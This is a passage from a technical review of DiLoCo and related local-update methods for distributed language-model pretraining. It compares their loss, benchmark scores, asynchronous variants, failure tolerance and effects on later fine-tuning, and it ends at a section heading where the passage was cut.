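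The paper writes this delay as τ and measures it in local steps, not in updates to the shared weights. By the stricter definition, the outer gradient is not stale, because the fragment's shared weights have not changed during the delay. The other workers' contributions do arrive late. On a 500-million-parameter model, the loss rose by less than 0.2% for delays of up to ten local steps. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps and used one in their main experiments.

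Streaming DiLoCo also compresses each number in the outer gradients to four bits, without measurable harm. If synchronous gradients take 16 bits, this reduces communication by another factor of four, for a total of 400 at H = 100. At 1 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens (word fragments), Streaming DiLoCo and synchronous training reached the same loss, 2.45. The team estimated that the run would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo over a link of one gigabit per second, and 1,097 hours with synchronous training. This test used only two workers, which is the easiest case for any local-update method.

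### Loss as models grow

The most systematic comparison is by Charles and colleagues, who trained seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight workers. Workers took 30 local steps between shared updates (H = 30), and each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Besides the separate searches over learning rates and batch sizes, they tried five outer learning rates for DiLoCo. For models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, where such searches would have taken too much compute, they predicted the settings from the smaller runs.

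The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss on held-out text was above or below that of synchronous training.

| Parameters | Synchronous loss | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
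| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

Up to 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo generally improved relative to synchronous training as models grew, although with two workers the gap barely changed between 335 million and 1.3 billion. Charles and colleagues fitted a power law to each method's losses, and the fitted loss falls faster with model size for DiLoCo, especially with many workers. According to these fits, DiLoCo with four workers should match synchronous training at around 4 billion parameters and have about 0.4% lower loss at 10 billion, but its loss in the actual 10-billion-parameter run was 0.3% higher.

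This failure doesn't refute the trend, because imperfect settings may have raised the large runs' loss. But the fits predict loss only to within a few percent, too coarsely to settle differences of a few tenths of a percent. The choice of settings mattered just as much. Charles and colleagues had two methods of predicting settings for DiLoCo and only one for synchronous training. The table uses the DiLoCo method they recommend, but with the other, one worker's loss at 10 billion parameters was 0.6% above that of synchronous training instead of 0.2% below it. Two workers had a lower loss than synchronous training with either method.

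A small percentage increase in loss corresponds to a larger percentage increase in perplexity. With eight workers at 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo's loss was 1.1% higher than that of synchronous training, which makes its perplexity 2.5% higher. *NoLoCo* (2025) compares DiLoCo with a variant that needs no averaging across all workers at once, and reports perplexities typically a few percent worse than synchronous training for both. These results largely agree with the scaling study, although they look worse because they are given as perplexity. The exception is a small model with 16 workers, where the gap reached 30%. In *NoLoCo*, as in the scaling study, the gap shrank in larger models and grew with more workers.

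DiLoCo's clearest advantage was at large batch sizes. As the batch grew, synchronous training quickly got worse, while DiLoCo's loss changed little. The best batch size, combined across workers, also grew with the number of workers. The study's fitted formula gives a value about twice as large for eight workers as for one. Larger batches mean fewer sequential steps, so a developer with enough machines can finish training sooner, even on a fast network.

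Models with lower loss mostly scored higher on three tests of common sense and elementary science (HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy). DiLoCo with one worker did better than synchronous training in nearly all settings, and with large batches DiLoCo with several workers did too. The pattern was essentially the same when models trained on up to 16 times as much text. Synchronizing less often raised the loss, but less in larger models.

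### One worker and its outer optimizer

One-worker DiLoCo is AdamW with an extra momentum step every H steps. Comparing it with runs on several workers shows what distribution alone costs.

At 2.4 billion parameters, synchronous training reached a loss of 2.326, and adding the outer optimizer on one worker lowered it to 2.317. Spreading the same training over eight workers raised the loss to 2.351, an increase of about 1.5%. The table shows 1.1% because it compares eight workers with synchronous training, so the optimizer's improvement offsets part of the increase from distribution. With two workers the loss was 2.323, slightly better than synchronous training but worse than one worker, so DiLoCo's advantage at this size came entirely from the optimizer. At 10 billion parameters, one and two workers reached the same loss, so distribution appears not to have raised it.

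DiLoCo also tolerated large batches with only one worker. When Charles and colleagues doubled or quadrupled the batch size, synchronous training performed much worse, but one-worker DiLoCo performed almost as well as before. A developer could therefore get this benefit without spreading training over several sites.

The outer step resembles an older method, Lookahead, which repeatedly moves the weights part of the way from where a stretch of training began to where it ended. Two later methods don't distribute training across workers. *SNOO* (Kallusky, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applies the Nesterov outer step to ordinary training and reportedly improves on Lookahead. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues, 2025) replaces the occasional outer step with a smooth average of the weights at every step and reportedly improves on one-worker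 DiLoCo.

The details of the outer step can matter more than the number of workers. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) proposes IsoLoCo, which evens out the strength of the directions in the outer gradient before applying Nesterov momentum. A similar outer step, modelled on the Muon optimizer, ended with a loss 3.4% higher. That gap is wider than the gap between one and eight workers in the scaling study's largest tuned models.

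### Muon as the inner optimizer

The local optimizer determines the updates that the workers average. In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced AdamW with Muon for most of the network and left the rest of DiLoCo unchanged. They tuned both versions and their synchronous counterparts at five sizes from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters, with up to 16 workers and H = 30.

Muon is the better optimizer even in synchronous training, so a lower loss for MuLoCo would be little evidence that it handles distributed training better. Thérien and colleagues therefore compared DiLoCo and MuLoCo each with its own synchronous baseline. On a 416-million-parameter model, both beat their baselines with one or two workers. With more than two, both did worse than their baselines, but the gap grew more slowly for MuLoCo as workers were added.

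To find out why, the team took checkpoints from synchronous runs, continued each for 30 steps with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 workers, and measured how closely the direction of each outer gradient matched that of the one-worker run. The match weakened with more workers, but it stayed closer with Muon than with AdamW. Averaging also cancelled more of the strongest directions in AdamW's updates than in Muon's. Muon's steps are all about the same size, whereas AdamW's vary between workers, so a few large steps can dominate the average. Thérien and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements don't prove that the cancellation causes the higher loss.

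They then trained six 15-billion-parameter models, one per method, using settings extrapolated from the smaller runs. The scores are percentages. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The last column is the average score on MMLU and six other tests.

| Method | Loss | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous AdamW | 1.887 | 57.20 | 66.18 |
| Synchronous Muon | 1.864 | 59.14 | 66.80 |
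| DiLoCo, 1 worker | 1.891 | 59.80 | 66.94 |
| MuLoCo, 1 worker | 1.884 | 59.49 | 66.96 |
| DiLoCo, 16 workers | 1.906 | 54.15 | 65.68 |
| MuLoCo, 16 workers | 1.917 | 56.96 | 65.94 |

At 15 billion parameters, MuLoCo with 16 workers lost its earlier advantage and had a higher loss than DiLoCo. MuLoCo's loss was 2.8% above that of synchronous Muon, while DiLoCo's was 1.0% above that of synchronous AdamW. One-worker DiLoCo also failed to beat synchronous AdamW, contrary to the pattern in the scaling study. The batch sizes differed, and one-worker MuLoCo used a batch of about 16 million tokens, which later tests suggested was larger than optimal. These runs show that local updates remain workable at this size, but they are weak evidence about which method is best.

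### What equal loss leaves open

Equal loss rules out a large overall cost to DiLoCo, but models with the same average loss can still have different strengths.

The 15-billion-parameter runs contain a possible example. Synchronous AdamW and one-worker DiLoCo had losses within about 0.2% of each other, but DiLoCo scored 2.6 points higher on MMLU. With 16 workers, MuLoCo had a higher loss than DiLoCo but scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU. There was only one run per method and batch sizes differed, so chance or batch size could explain either difference. The first difference cannot come from distributing training across workers, because DiLoCo used only one.

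The Streaming DiLoCo runs with equal loss are a cleaner comparison. After 250 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo scored 54.2% on HellaSwag and synchronous training scored 53.9%. On PIQA the scores were 71.4% and 70.5%, and on ARC-Easy they were 41.9% and 44.2%. The ARC-Easy gap is the largest of the three, but the two methods had tied on that test after 100 billion tokens, and Charles and colleagues found the test noisy. These results give little reason to think the models differed in ability, although three multiple-choice tests would miss many kinds of difference.

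The outer optimizer is more likely to change which solution a model reaches than distributing the training is. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that an optimizer affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) supports this with models of financial time series, in which different optimizers produced different functions with statistically indistinguishable test losses. Financial data contain little signal, so many functions fit about equally well, and the effect could be weaker in language. But *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) also finds that language models pretrained with different optimizers differ in their weight structure and internal activations.

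DiLoCo adds an outer optimizer, so it could plausibly have such effects even with one worker. Thérien and colleagues suggest that the outer step favours solutions where successive updates point in similar directions, as a related method called Reptile does. They suggest this could explain why one-worker DiLoCo gains more with AdamW, whose steps are less aligned to begin with. If they are right, the outer optimizer has an implicit bias similar to the gradient alignment that local SGD produces.

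Most evidence about the workers' weights comes from partway through training. In the 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that when the workers had different kinds of text, the similarity between their outer gradients became more variable towards the end. They took this as a sign that each worker was heading for a different nearby minimum. In the alignment tests with Muon and AdamW, several workers together moved the shared weights in a different direction than a single worker did, even within one round. Some of that difference is sampling noise, and training paths that diverge can still produce models that behave alike.

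The main DiLoCo studies compare finished models by loss and test scores, not by their internal representations or how often their predictions disagree. Comparing representations or predictions would need synchronous, one-worker DiLoCo and multi-worker DiLoCo models at the same loss, with several random seeds for each. If models from different methods disagreed no more often than models trained with the same method but different seeds, there would be little sign that the method had changed what they learned. If they disagreed more often, the one-worker models would show whether the outer optimizer or splitting training across workers was responsible.

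## Removing the wait from DiLoCo

One simple way to remove the wait from DiLoCo is for the server to apply each outer gradient as soon as it arrives, as asynchronous SGD does with ordinary gradients. Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* and got a worse model than ordinary DiLoCo produces, even when all the workers were equally fast.

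### Outer gradients applied one by one

They took a 20-million-parameter language model that had trained for 24,000 steps and continued training it on four workers for 64,000 steps each, with H = 50. Simulated clocks, set from the timings of real devices, made some workers faster than others. The table gives the final perplexities.

| Method | Equally fast workers | Very unequal workers |
|---|---|---|
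| One worker with a fourfold batch | 42.47 | 42.47 |
| DiLoCo | 41.35 | 41.35 |
| Asynchronous DiLoCo | 44.27 | 44.27 |
| Asynchronous DiLoCo with both remedies described below | 41.27 | 41.13 |

Unequal speeds did not make the asynchronous version worse, so the long delays of slow workers can't be the main cause. When speeds are equal, all four workers return their outer gradients at the same time. DiLoCo averages these gradients and takes one outer step, while the asynchronous version applies them one after another in four outer steps, so they are zero, one, two and three updates late.

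Without outer momentum, such short delays did no visible harm, and the asynchronous version reached a lower perplexity than the synchronous one. Nesterov momentum improved both, but it helped the synchronous version far more.

Some algebra shows how momentum and one-by-one updates interact. With velocity v, momentum m and outer learning rate α, a single Nesterov step on the outer gradient G changes the shared weights by

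−α[m²v + (1+m)G]

and leaves a velocity of mv + G. If all four workers return the same G and the server applies them in turn, the total change is

−α[m²(1+m+m²+m³)v + (4+4m+3m²+2m³+m⁴)G]

and the new velocity is m⁴v + (1+m+m²+m³)G. At m = 0.9, the multiple of G in the weight change rises from 1.9 to 12.1, and the server keeps only 66% of the old velocity instead of 90%.

Dividing each outer gradient by four, as averaging would, reduces the 12.1 to 3.0 but does not fix the faster decay. A velocity with m = 0.9 averages over roughly the last ten outer gradients. In DiLoCo, each of these is already an average over four workers, so the velocity combines 40 contributions. In the asynchronous version, each comes from a single worker, so the velocity combines only ten and is noisier. A higher m would average over more outer gradients, but it would also enlarge the steps.

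Liu and colleagues conclude that lowering the learning rate alone cannot fix the imbalance. Algebraically, raising m and lowering α together could still work, since an m of about 0.974 decays as much over four updates as 0.9 does over one, and a much lower α would limit the step size. They tuned each pair of optimizers separately and still saw the gap, and they acknowledge that its precise cause is unclear.

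Older corrections for staleness did not close the gap. Shrinking late outer gradients in proportion to 1/√(1+τ) helped slightly. Neither discarding gradients more than ten updates late nor using delay compensation helped much. Delay compensation later failed for Zmushko and colleagues too. Collecting several outer gradients in a buffer and averaging them before each Nesterov step closed much of the gap, but it made early training unstable.

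### Delayed momentum and fewer steps for slow workers

The buffer's partial success suggested the first remedy, delayed Nesterov. The server divides each outer gradient by N and applies it on arrival, without momentum, while keeping a running sum of the outer gradients. At every Nth arrival, it also updates the velocity with the average of the last N outer gradients and adds one momentum step. If N equals the number of workers and all workers run at the same speed, the small steps and the momentum step add up to exactly the synchronous update. The difference between 41.27 and 41.35 in the table is therefore numerical error, as Liu and colleagues note, and other differences of that size mean little.

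Their second remedy, dynamic local updates, sets each worker's number of local steps in proportion to its speed. If the fastest worker takes 50 steps, a worker half as fast takes 25, and the two finish at about the same time. The server can also wait for a short grace period after the first update arrives, so that workers finishing close together restart from the same weights.

With both remedies, the asynchronous version matched DiLoCo on models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters. On the largest model, its perplexity was 17.26 and DiLoCo's was 17.23. With 16 workers on the smallest model, the remedies lowered the perplexity from 44.23 to 40.98, but a single worker with a batch 16 times the usual size reached 40.60.

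Both remedies work by bringing back parts of synchronous DiLoCo. Delayed Nesterov restores one momentum update per round, and dynamic local updates make the workers return their updates together. Training is still faster because a slow worker does less work in each round instead of holding up the others.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, applies a similar idea to much larger models and adds protection against failures. It builds on Streaming DiLoCo, which synchronizes a model in fragments. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronizes each one every 24 steps, so one fragment is due at every step. A central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, holds the shared weights. For each fragment:

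1. Every worker trains without pausing and reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received the fragment.
2. When the fragment is due, the synchronizer waits for reports from at least K workers, the minimum quorum.
3. It then waits a little longer for others, during the grace window.
4. It fetches the fragment from the workers that reported in time, combines their changes into an outer gradient and takes a Nesterov step.
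5. It sends the new fragment to the workers, which overwrite their own copies and carry on.

No worker waits for another, and a failed worker drops out of the combination. However, overwriting a fragment erases the changes a worker made to it during the transfer, which normally takes two steps. In the published algorithm, an active worker that misses the deadline also gets the new fragment, so it loses all the changes it has made to that fragment since the last update.

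The grace window doesn't slow training because it fits into time that would otherwise go unused. Workers keep training for two steps while an update is under way, which gives the synchronizer two seconds if each step takes one second. Reaching the quorum might take 0.3 seconds and combining and sending the fragment another 0.5, leaving 1.2 seconds. The synchronizer waits for more workers during part of that time and keeps the rest as a safety margin.

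Workers that report in time may have done very different amounts of work. The synchronizer weights each one by the number of tokens it has processed, multiplied by its tokens per step. Compared with a worker that has taken 24 steps with full batches, a slow worker that has taken 12 such steps gets half the weight. A worker that has lost half its chips and taken 24 steps with half-size batches gets a quarter. The last two have processed the same amount of text, but the rule gives more weight to fewer steps with larger batches.

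Plain averaging would also make the size of the outer step depend on which workers met the deadline. If outer gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the average of two has length 0.71 and the average of eight has length 0.35. Google's method, radial-directional averaging, averages the lengths and directions separately and then recombines them, so the step has length 1 in both cases. According to the team, this makes the outer optimizer less sensitive to its settings and improves results with many workers. The method cannot reduce noise in the direction when only a few workers take part.

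### Training through simulated failures

The team tested the system by training versions of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, on text and images. Eight workers used a quorum of one and a grace window of up to one step. The baseline was elastic data-parallel training, which drops failed machines and continues after a pause to reconfigure. In the harshest test, the team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. The real hardware was far smaller, so they shrank batches and interrupted workers as failures in a large cluster would have. The table shows results for a 5-billion-parameter model after training on 1 trillion tokens. "Useful machine time" is the share of allocated time spent on training steps, and each score is an average percentage over seven tests.

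| Measure | Data-parallel, no failures | Decoupled, no failures | Data-parallel, 1.2 million chips | Decoupled, 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful machine time | 100% | 100% | 58% | 88% |
| Text | 70.1 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Vision | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.4 | 58.6 |

These differences are about as large as those between data-parallel runs. Across three failure rates, the data-parallel models scored from 69.7 to 70.1 on text and from 58.5 to 59.4 on vision. Their scores varied more on single tests. On MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, they ranged from 32.4 to 36.2. A change in abilities would have to be larger than this range to stand out on one test.

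The results also held for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. These models need a loss term that spreads tokens evenly over the sub-networks, and here each worker could balance only its own tokens. Even so, a model with 2.8 billion active parameters averaged 67.9 on text when trained without failures and 68.4 with them, against 68.4 for data-parallel training. Image captioning was an exception, with the data-parallel model scoring 89.0 and the two decoupled models 84.5 and 84.9. The gap might be real, since it appeared in both decoupled runs, but the 5-billion-parameter models showed no consistent gap of that size. Further comparisons on dense models of up to 9 billion parameters showed no overall penalty, and the paper reports none after post-training either.

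Because workers can join and leave during training, a run can also use spare machines temporarily. The team increased the number of workers from 4 to 16 for half the computation in a 2-billion-parameter run. Training time fell to 62% of the original, compared with 80% for data-parallel training with the same extra machines, and the average text score barely changed, from 60.6 to 60.7.

### Runs across distant sites

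Google has also used the method between real data centres. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, describes a 12-billion-parameter model that trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The same post reports 88% useful machine time under heavy failures, compared with 27% for data-parallel training. The 27% matches the paper's simulation of a baseline that cannot drop failed machines. The elastic baseline, which reaches 58%, is the fairer comparison.

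In November 2026, Core Automation trained a mixture-of-experts model of roughly 32 billion parameters across a much greater distance, using two sites about 9,000 miles apart. The company described the run in *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands*. Core Automation is former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek's new laboratory. It aims to automate its own research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

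Light in optical fibre needs at least 0.14 seconds for a round trip over that distance. A run that exchanged gradients at every step would incur this delay each time, but with 100 local steps between exchanges, the delay averages about 1.5 milliseconds a step. Distance therefore matters much less than the link's capacity for local-update methods. Using only two sites is also the mildest case of distributed training, and in Charles and colleagues' scaling study, DiLoCo with two workers came close to the synchronous loss.

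### What happened without the grace window

All the good results for Decoupled DiLoCo so far come from runs with the grace window on. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes one experiment with it off. Eight workers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens, four on one generation of Google's chips and four on another. The slowest worker was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation in speed.

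| Measure | Wait for all 8 workers | Quorum of 1, no grace window | Quorum of 1, with grace window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful machine time | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Text average | 54.4 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| HellaSwag | 51.4 | 42.6 | 51.8 |
| BoolQ | 55.8 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| Vision average | 37.6 | 25.7 | 37.0 |
| Image captions | 62.9 | 43.4 | 62.6 |
| MMMU | 19.3 | 9.4 | 12.2 |

Without the window, the synchronizer usually collected one worker at a time. The team notes that this resembles the setting of Liu and colleagues, where outer momentum worked badly. Lost work may have added to the damage, since an update from one worker would have overwritten the other seven workers' recent changes to the fragment. The experiment does not separate these two causes, and the grace window removes both.

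The vision average dropped nearly 12 points and the text average only 3, but part of that gap comes from the tests rather than from selective damage to the model's ability to use images. All seven text tests offer fixed choices, so guessing would average about 37%, while most of the vision tests require a written answer that is hard to guess. Counting only the points above guessing, the text average fell by about 17% and the vision average by 32%. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell by a third on this scale, about as much as vision did. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose, but all three models scored below the roughly 62% that always answering "yes" would earn. That rise offsets some of the loss in the text average.

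The damaged model may also just be less trained. Elsewhere in the paper, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with four workers on 128 billion tokens scored 60.6 on text and 46.2 on vision. It beat the eight-worker model that waited for everyone by 6.2 points on text and 8.6 on vision, or about 1.4 vision points for every text point. Without the grace window, the model lost four vision points for every text point. This is only weak evidence that the damage is more than a setback in training, because image skills may appear quite suddenly at an early stage and the two runs had different numbers of workers.

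An earlier checkpoint of the run that waited for every worker would be a better comparison. If that checkpoint scored 51.4 on text and about 25.7 on vision, then removing the window only slowed learning. If it scored much higher on vision, then one-by-one updates changed which abilities the model acquired first. Comparing the two runs at equal loss would serve the same purpose.

The grace window restored nearly all benchmark scores except MMMU. On MMMU, all three models scored below the level expected from guessing, which is above 20%, so they probably often failed to answer in the expected format. The difference in their MMMU scores is therefore weak evidence about reasoning. The higher text average with the window, 55.3 against 54.4, comes mostly from BoolQ and is not evidence that asynchronous training improved the model.

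The experiment shows that a modest difference in speed can do serious damage when the synchronizer doesn't wait at all. It tested only quorums of one and eight, with a single pattern of worker speeds, so it doesn't show how many workers an update needs. It also doesn't show whether a larger model or a longer run would recover without the window.

### Slow workers with unusual data

Worker speeds differed far more in the tests in *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026). Five workers took between 0.74 and 7.50 seconds per step, and the server applied each outer gradient on arrival. The fastest worker supplied 58.2% of all updates, and its outer gradients were on average 0.72 updates late. The two slowest together supplied 12%, and theirs were on average 14.38 and 16.50 updates late. In some runs each worker also had text in only one language, so a slow worker's outer gradients were both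 old and different from the rest.

HeLoCo, the correction they propose, uses the outer momentum twice. A worker starts its local steps from a point slightly ahead of the shared weights, where momentum is about to take them. When its outer gradient comes back, the server compares each tensor, such as one weight matrix, with the momentum for the same tensor:

- If the two point in similar directions, the server leaves the tensor unchanged.
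- If they are only weakly aligned, it turns the tensor towards the momentum and keeps its length.
- If they conflict, it shrinks the part that opposes the momentum and leaves the rest alone.

For example, suppose a tensor has two entries, its outer gradient is (−3, 4) and the momentum points along (1, 0). Only the −3 opposes the momentum, so halving that component gives (−1.5, 4).

The table shows final training losses for a small GPT-style model on workers of unequal speed.

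| Data | No correction | Look-ahead for the whole model | HeLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture for every worker | 7.89 | 7.41 | 7.35 |
| One language per worker | 8.29 | 7.96 | 7.91 |

Most of the improvement came from looking ahead, which an earlier method already did. HeLoCo lowered the loss by a further 0.06 when all workers had the same mixture and by 0.05 when each had its own language, so it helped no more with separate languages, where its finer correction should matter most. A loss of 7.91 is a perplexity of about 2,700, so these models were at a very early stage of learning, and the ranking of the methods could change later.

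The correction might work against the slow workers' languages. Because the fastest worker supplies most of the updates, the momentum mostly reflects its language. A slow worker's outer gradient could conflict with the momentum because it is stale or because its language requires different changes to the weights, and HeLoCo treats both cases the same way. The average loss could fall while the model learned less of a rare language, so the important measure is the loss on each slow worker's own language.

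When each worker trains on a different language, synchronous DiLoCo gives every language an equal share of the training, because every worker takes the same number of steps per round. Without the wait, languages on faster workers get a larger share, and no correction for staleness addresses this. In the earlier example, two workers' losses have their optima at 0 and 1, and averaging after 100 local steps settles at 0.50. If the first worker returned nine outer gradients for each one from the second, and the server took small outer steps, the weights would hover around 0.10, where the average loss is 0.81, compared with 0.31 at 0.50.

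Dynamic local updates even out the number of updates each worker sends, but slower workers still train on less text. When Al Asif and colleagues tried them, each worker supplied 19 to 22% of the updates, and the average delay fell to about four. But the slowest worker took only about a tenth as many local steps per update as the fastest, and the models were not consistently better. Liu and colleagues had instead had the server give each free worker a portion of the data whose training had fallen behind, so that a slow machine did not leave its share of the text undertrained. This works only if the data can be moved between machines, and private data usually has to stay on its owner's machines.

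## Whether the training method affects later fine-tuning

A newly pretrained language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a much smaller set of conversations, instructions and worked problems. Two models with similar scores before fine-tuning can respond to it differently, so a pretraining method could have effects that appear only afterward.

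### The nanochat experiment

The strongest reported evidence of such a difference comes from nanochat, an open-source project that covers every stage of building a small chatbot. In November 2025, a team cited in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* as Acker and colleagues added DiLoCo to nanochat's training loop. They pretrained one model of about 550 million parameters using DiLoCo, with eight workers and H = 100, and another using ordinary data-parallel training. Each model then went through nanochat's two later stages with the same method used to pretrain it. The first stage, mid-training, introduces conversations and multiple-choice questions, and the second is supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. In a third run, the team took the weights pretrained with DiLoCo and used data-parallel training for the later stages.

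| Pretraining | Later stages | CORE before fine-tuning | MMLU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | Data-parallel | 0.2065 | 33.0% |
| DiLoCo | DiLoCo | 0.1788 | 24.7% |
| DiLoCo | Data-parallel | 0.1788 | 24.5% |

CORE averages 22 tests on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

The third run did not recover, although it should have if DiLoCo had disturbed only the later stages. The team concluded that DiLoCo had caused "irreversible representation drift", meaning that the model's internal encoding of text had moved to a state that fine-tuning could not repair. The size of the loss on MMLU gives this claim some support. Before fine-tuning, the DiLoCo model had 87% of the baseline's CORE score. After fine-tuning, the baseline scored 8 points above guessing on MMLU, but the DiLoCo model did no better than guessing.

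The team blamed asynchronous updates, but it had used standard DiLoCo, which is synchronous, so delay cannot have caused the problem.

### A base model that was already behind

The team called DiLoCo's pretraining loss competitive, but it was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the baseline's, so its perplexity was 16 to 22% higher. In the scaling study by Charles and colleagues, halving both a synchronous model's parameters and its training text raised the loss by roughly the same amount.

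The gap is also large by DiLoCo's standards. With eight workers and H = 30, Charles and colleagues' tuned models of 335 million and 1.3 billion parameters were only 0.06 and 0.03 behind. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 215-million-parameter model with eight workers that combined their weights only every 500 steps, and the model ended 0.08 behind.

The most direct comparison is *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (Wiesner, Becker and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group. They trained the same size of nanochat model at sites that ran when the local grid had surplus clean electricity. As a reference, they ran two sites continuously, taking a plain average of the weights about every 220 local steps. Final training perplexity was 15.5, against 14.8 on a single site, a gap of about 0.05 in loss. The November run had more workers and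 an outer optimizer, and either could account for its larger gap. Wiesner and colleagues did not fine-tune their models or cite the November result. They took other groups' work as a sign that the optimization method is not a bottleneck.

MMLU is a poor test for a model this weak. Its questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average, and on about 14,000 questions a guessing model will nearly always score within a point of that. Both DiLoCo scores are therefore consistent with guessing. They cannot show whether the data-parallel stages repaired some of the damage, because a partly repaired model might still be guessing.

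Nanochat models seem to learn the four-choice format only after pretraining. The model card for *nanochat-d24* (2026), a version with 1.38 billion parameters, lists an MMLU score of 23.6% after pretraining and 35.3% after fine-tuning. On the science questions in ARC-Easy, the score rises from 23.9% to 52.6%. In the short later stages, the model probably learned to match answers it already knew to the letters A to D, rather than learning that much science. If a base model has to be good enough before it can learn this matching, a moderately weaker model could fail to learn it and lose the full 8 points.

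The same card lists 31.5% for the official nanochat model of the size used in November, so the baseline's 33.0% looks normal. The November team also found lower scores in mathematics and programming. But the official model solves only 4.6% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a decline there would be hard to measure.

A matched-loss comparison would take little compute. The team could stop a data-parallel run when it reached the DiLoCo model's final loss, then fine-tune it in the same way. If that model also scored at chance on MMLU, under-training would be enough to explain the result. The team could also continue pretraining the DiLoCo model synchronously until its loss matched that of the full data-parallel run. This would test whether the damage was irreversible far better than a short fine-tuning stage can.

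### Poor settings, drift or a fault

Poor settings are a likely reason for the high loss. The November team borrowed its DiLoCo settings from Charles and colleagues, who had tuned them with AdamW as the inner optimizer. Nanochat trains many of its weights with Muon instead. Thérien and colleagues showed that Muon can work well as DiLoCo's inner optimizer, but they tuned the settings for Muon.

He and colleagues found that the outer settings can also matter a great deal during fine-tuning. They used eight workers to fine-tune Meta's pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations. Ordinary DiLoCo used settings from earlier work. Their own method, AutoLoCo, adjusts the synchronization interval during training and corrects the outer momentum and learning rate to match.

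| Measure after fine-tuning | Data-parallel | DiLoCo | AutoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on test conversations | 0.8745 | 0.9112 | 0.8766 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 25.6% | 15.2% | 22.6% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 61.8% | 56.0% | 61.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 37.2% | 32.7% | 32.9% |

The model trained with DiLoCo solved 25 of the 164 programming problems, compared with 42 for data-parallel training and 37 for AutoLoCo. All three runs began with the same weights, so differences in pretraining don't explain the different scores. Better outer settings recovered most of the lost performance in programming and reasoning, even though the workers communicated less often.

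The local-update runs did not match the data-parallel run on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. AutoLoCo almost matched the data-parallel loss but followed the instructions in 23 fewer of the 541 prompts. With 16 workers, both methods also scored below the data-parallel run, at 34.0% and 34.4%. Local-update training may make models worse at following instructions even when the loss is nearly equal, but all four runs were compared with the same data-parallel run, so a lucky score for that run would make all four look worse.

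Representation drift remains possible, but the nanochat team did not measure representations. One measure is RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions a model's internal activations effectively use. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that later training checkpoints had higher RankMe than earlier ones, and that their behaviour depended more on the choice of fine-tuning conversations. Longer pretraining alone can therefore change both a model's representations and its response to fine-tuning. Even if the two nanochat models had different representations, researchers would need to compare them at the same loss to attribute the difference to DiLoCo.

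There is some evidence that loss doesn't fully reflect what DiLoCo models can do. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studied models that see the same text many times. DiLoCo raised HellaSwag accuracy by about 1.7 to 3.1% over the stronger baseline, which was better than its validation loss suggested. But the comparison matched the number of optimizer steps, which doesn't guarantee equal compute, and used the best configuration for each measure separately.

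A fault in the code could also explain the nanochat result. In the third run, the later stages used ordinary data-parallel training, so the fault would have to be in the pretraining code, in the saved weights or in how the later stages loaded them. Small errors between stages can have large effects. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) gives an example from Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training. When the company fine-tuned its INTELLECT-1 model using a conversation format that omitted the marker that opens a text, the initial loss was about 15, compared with about 1.1 using the Llama 3.1 format.

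The nanochat team published its code, so others could look for such a fault. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or correction of the fine-tuning result. Under-training caused by poor settings is the simplest explanation, but the published runs don't rule out drift or a fault.

### Post-training after Decoupled DiLoCo

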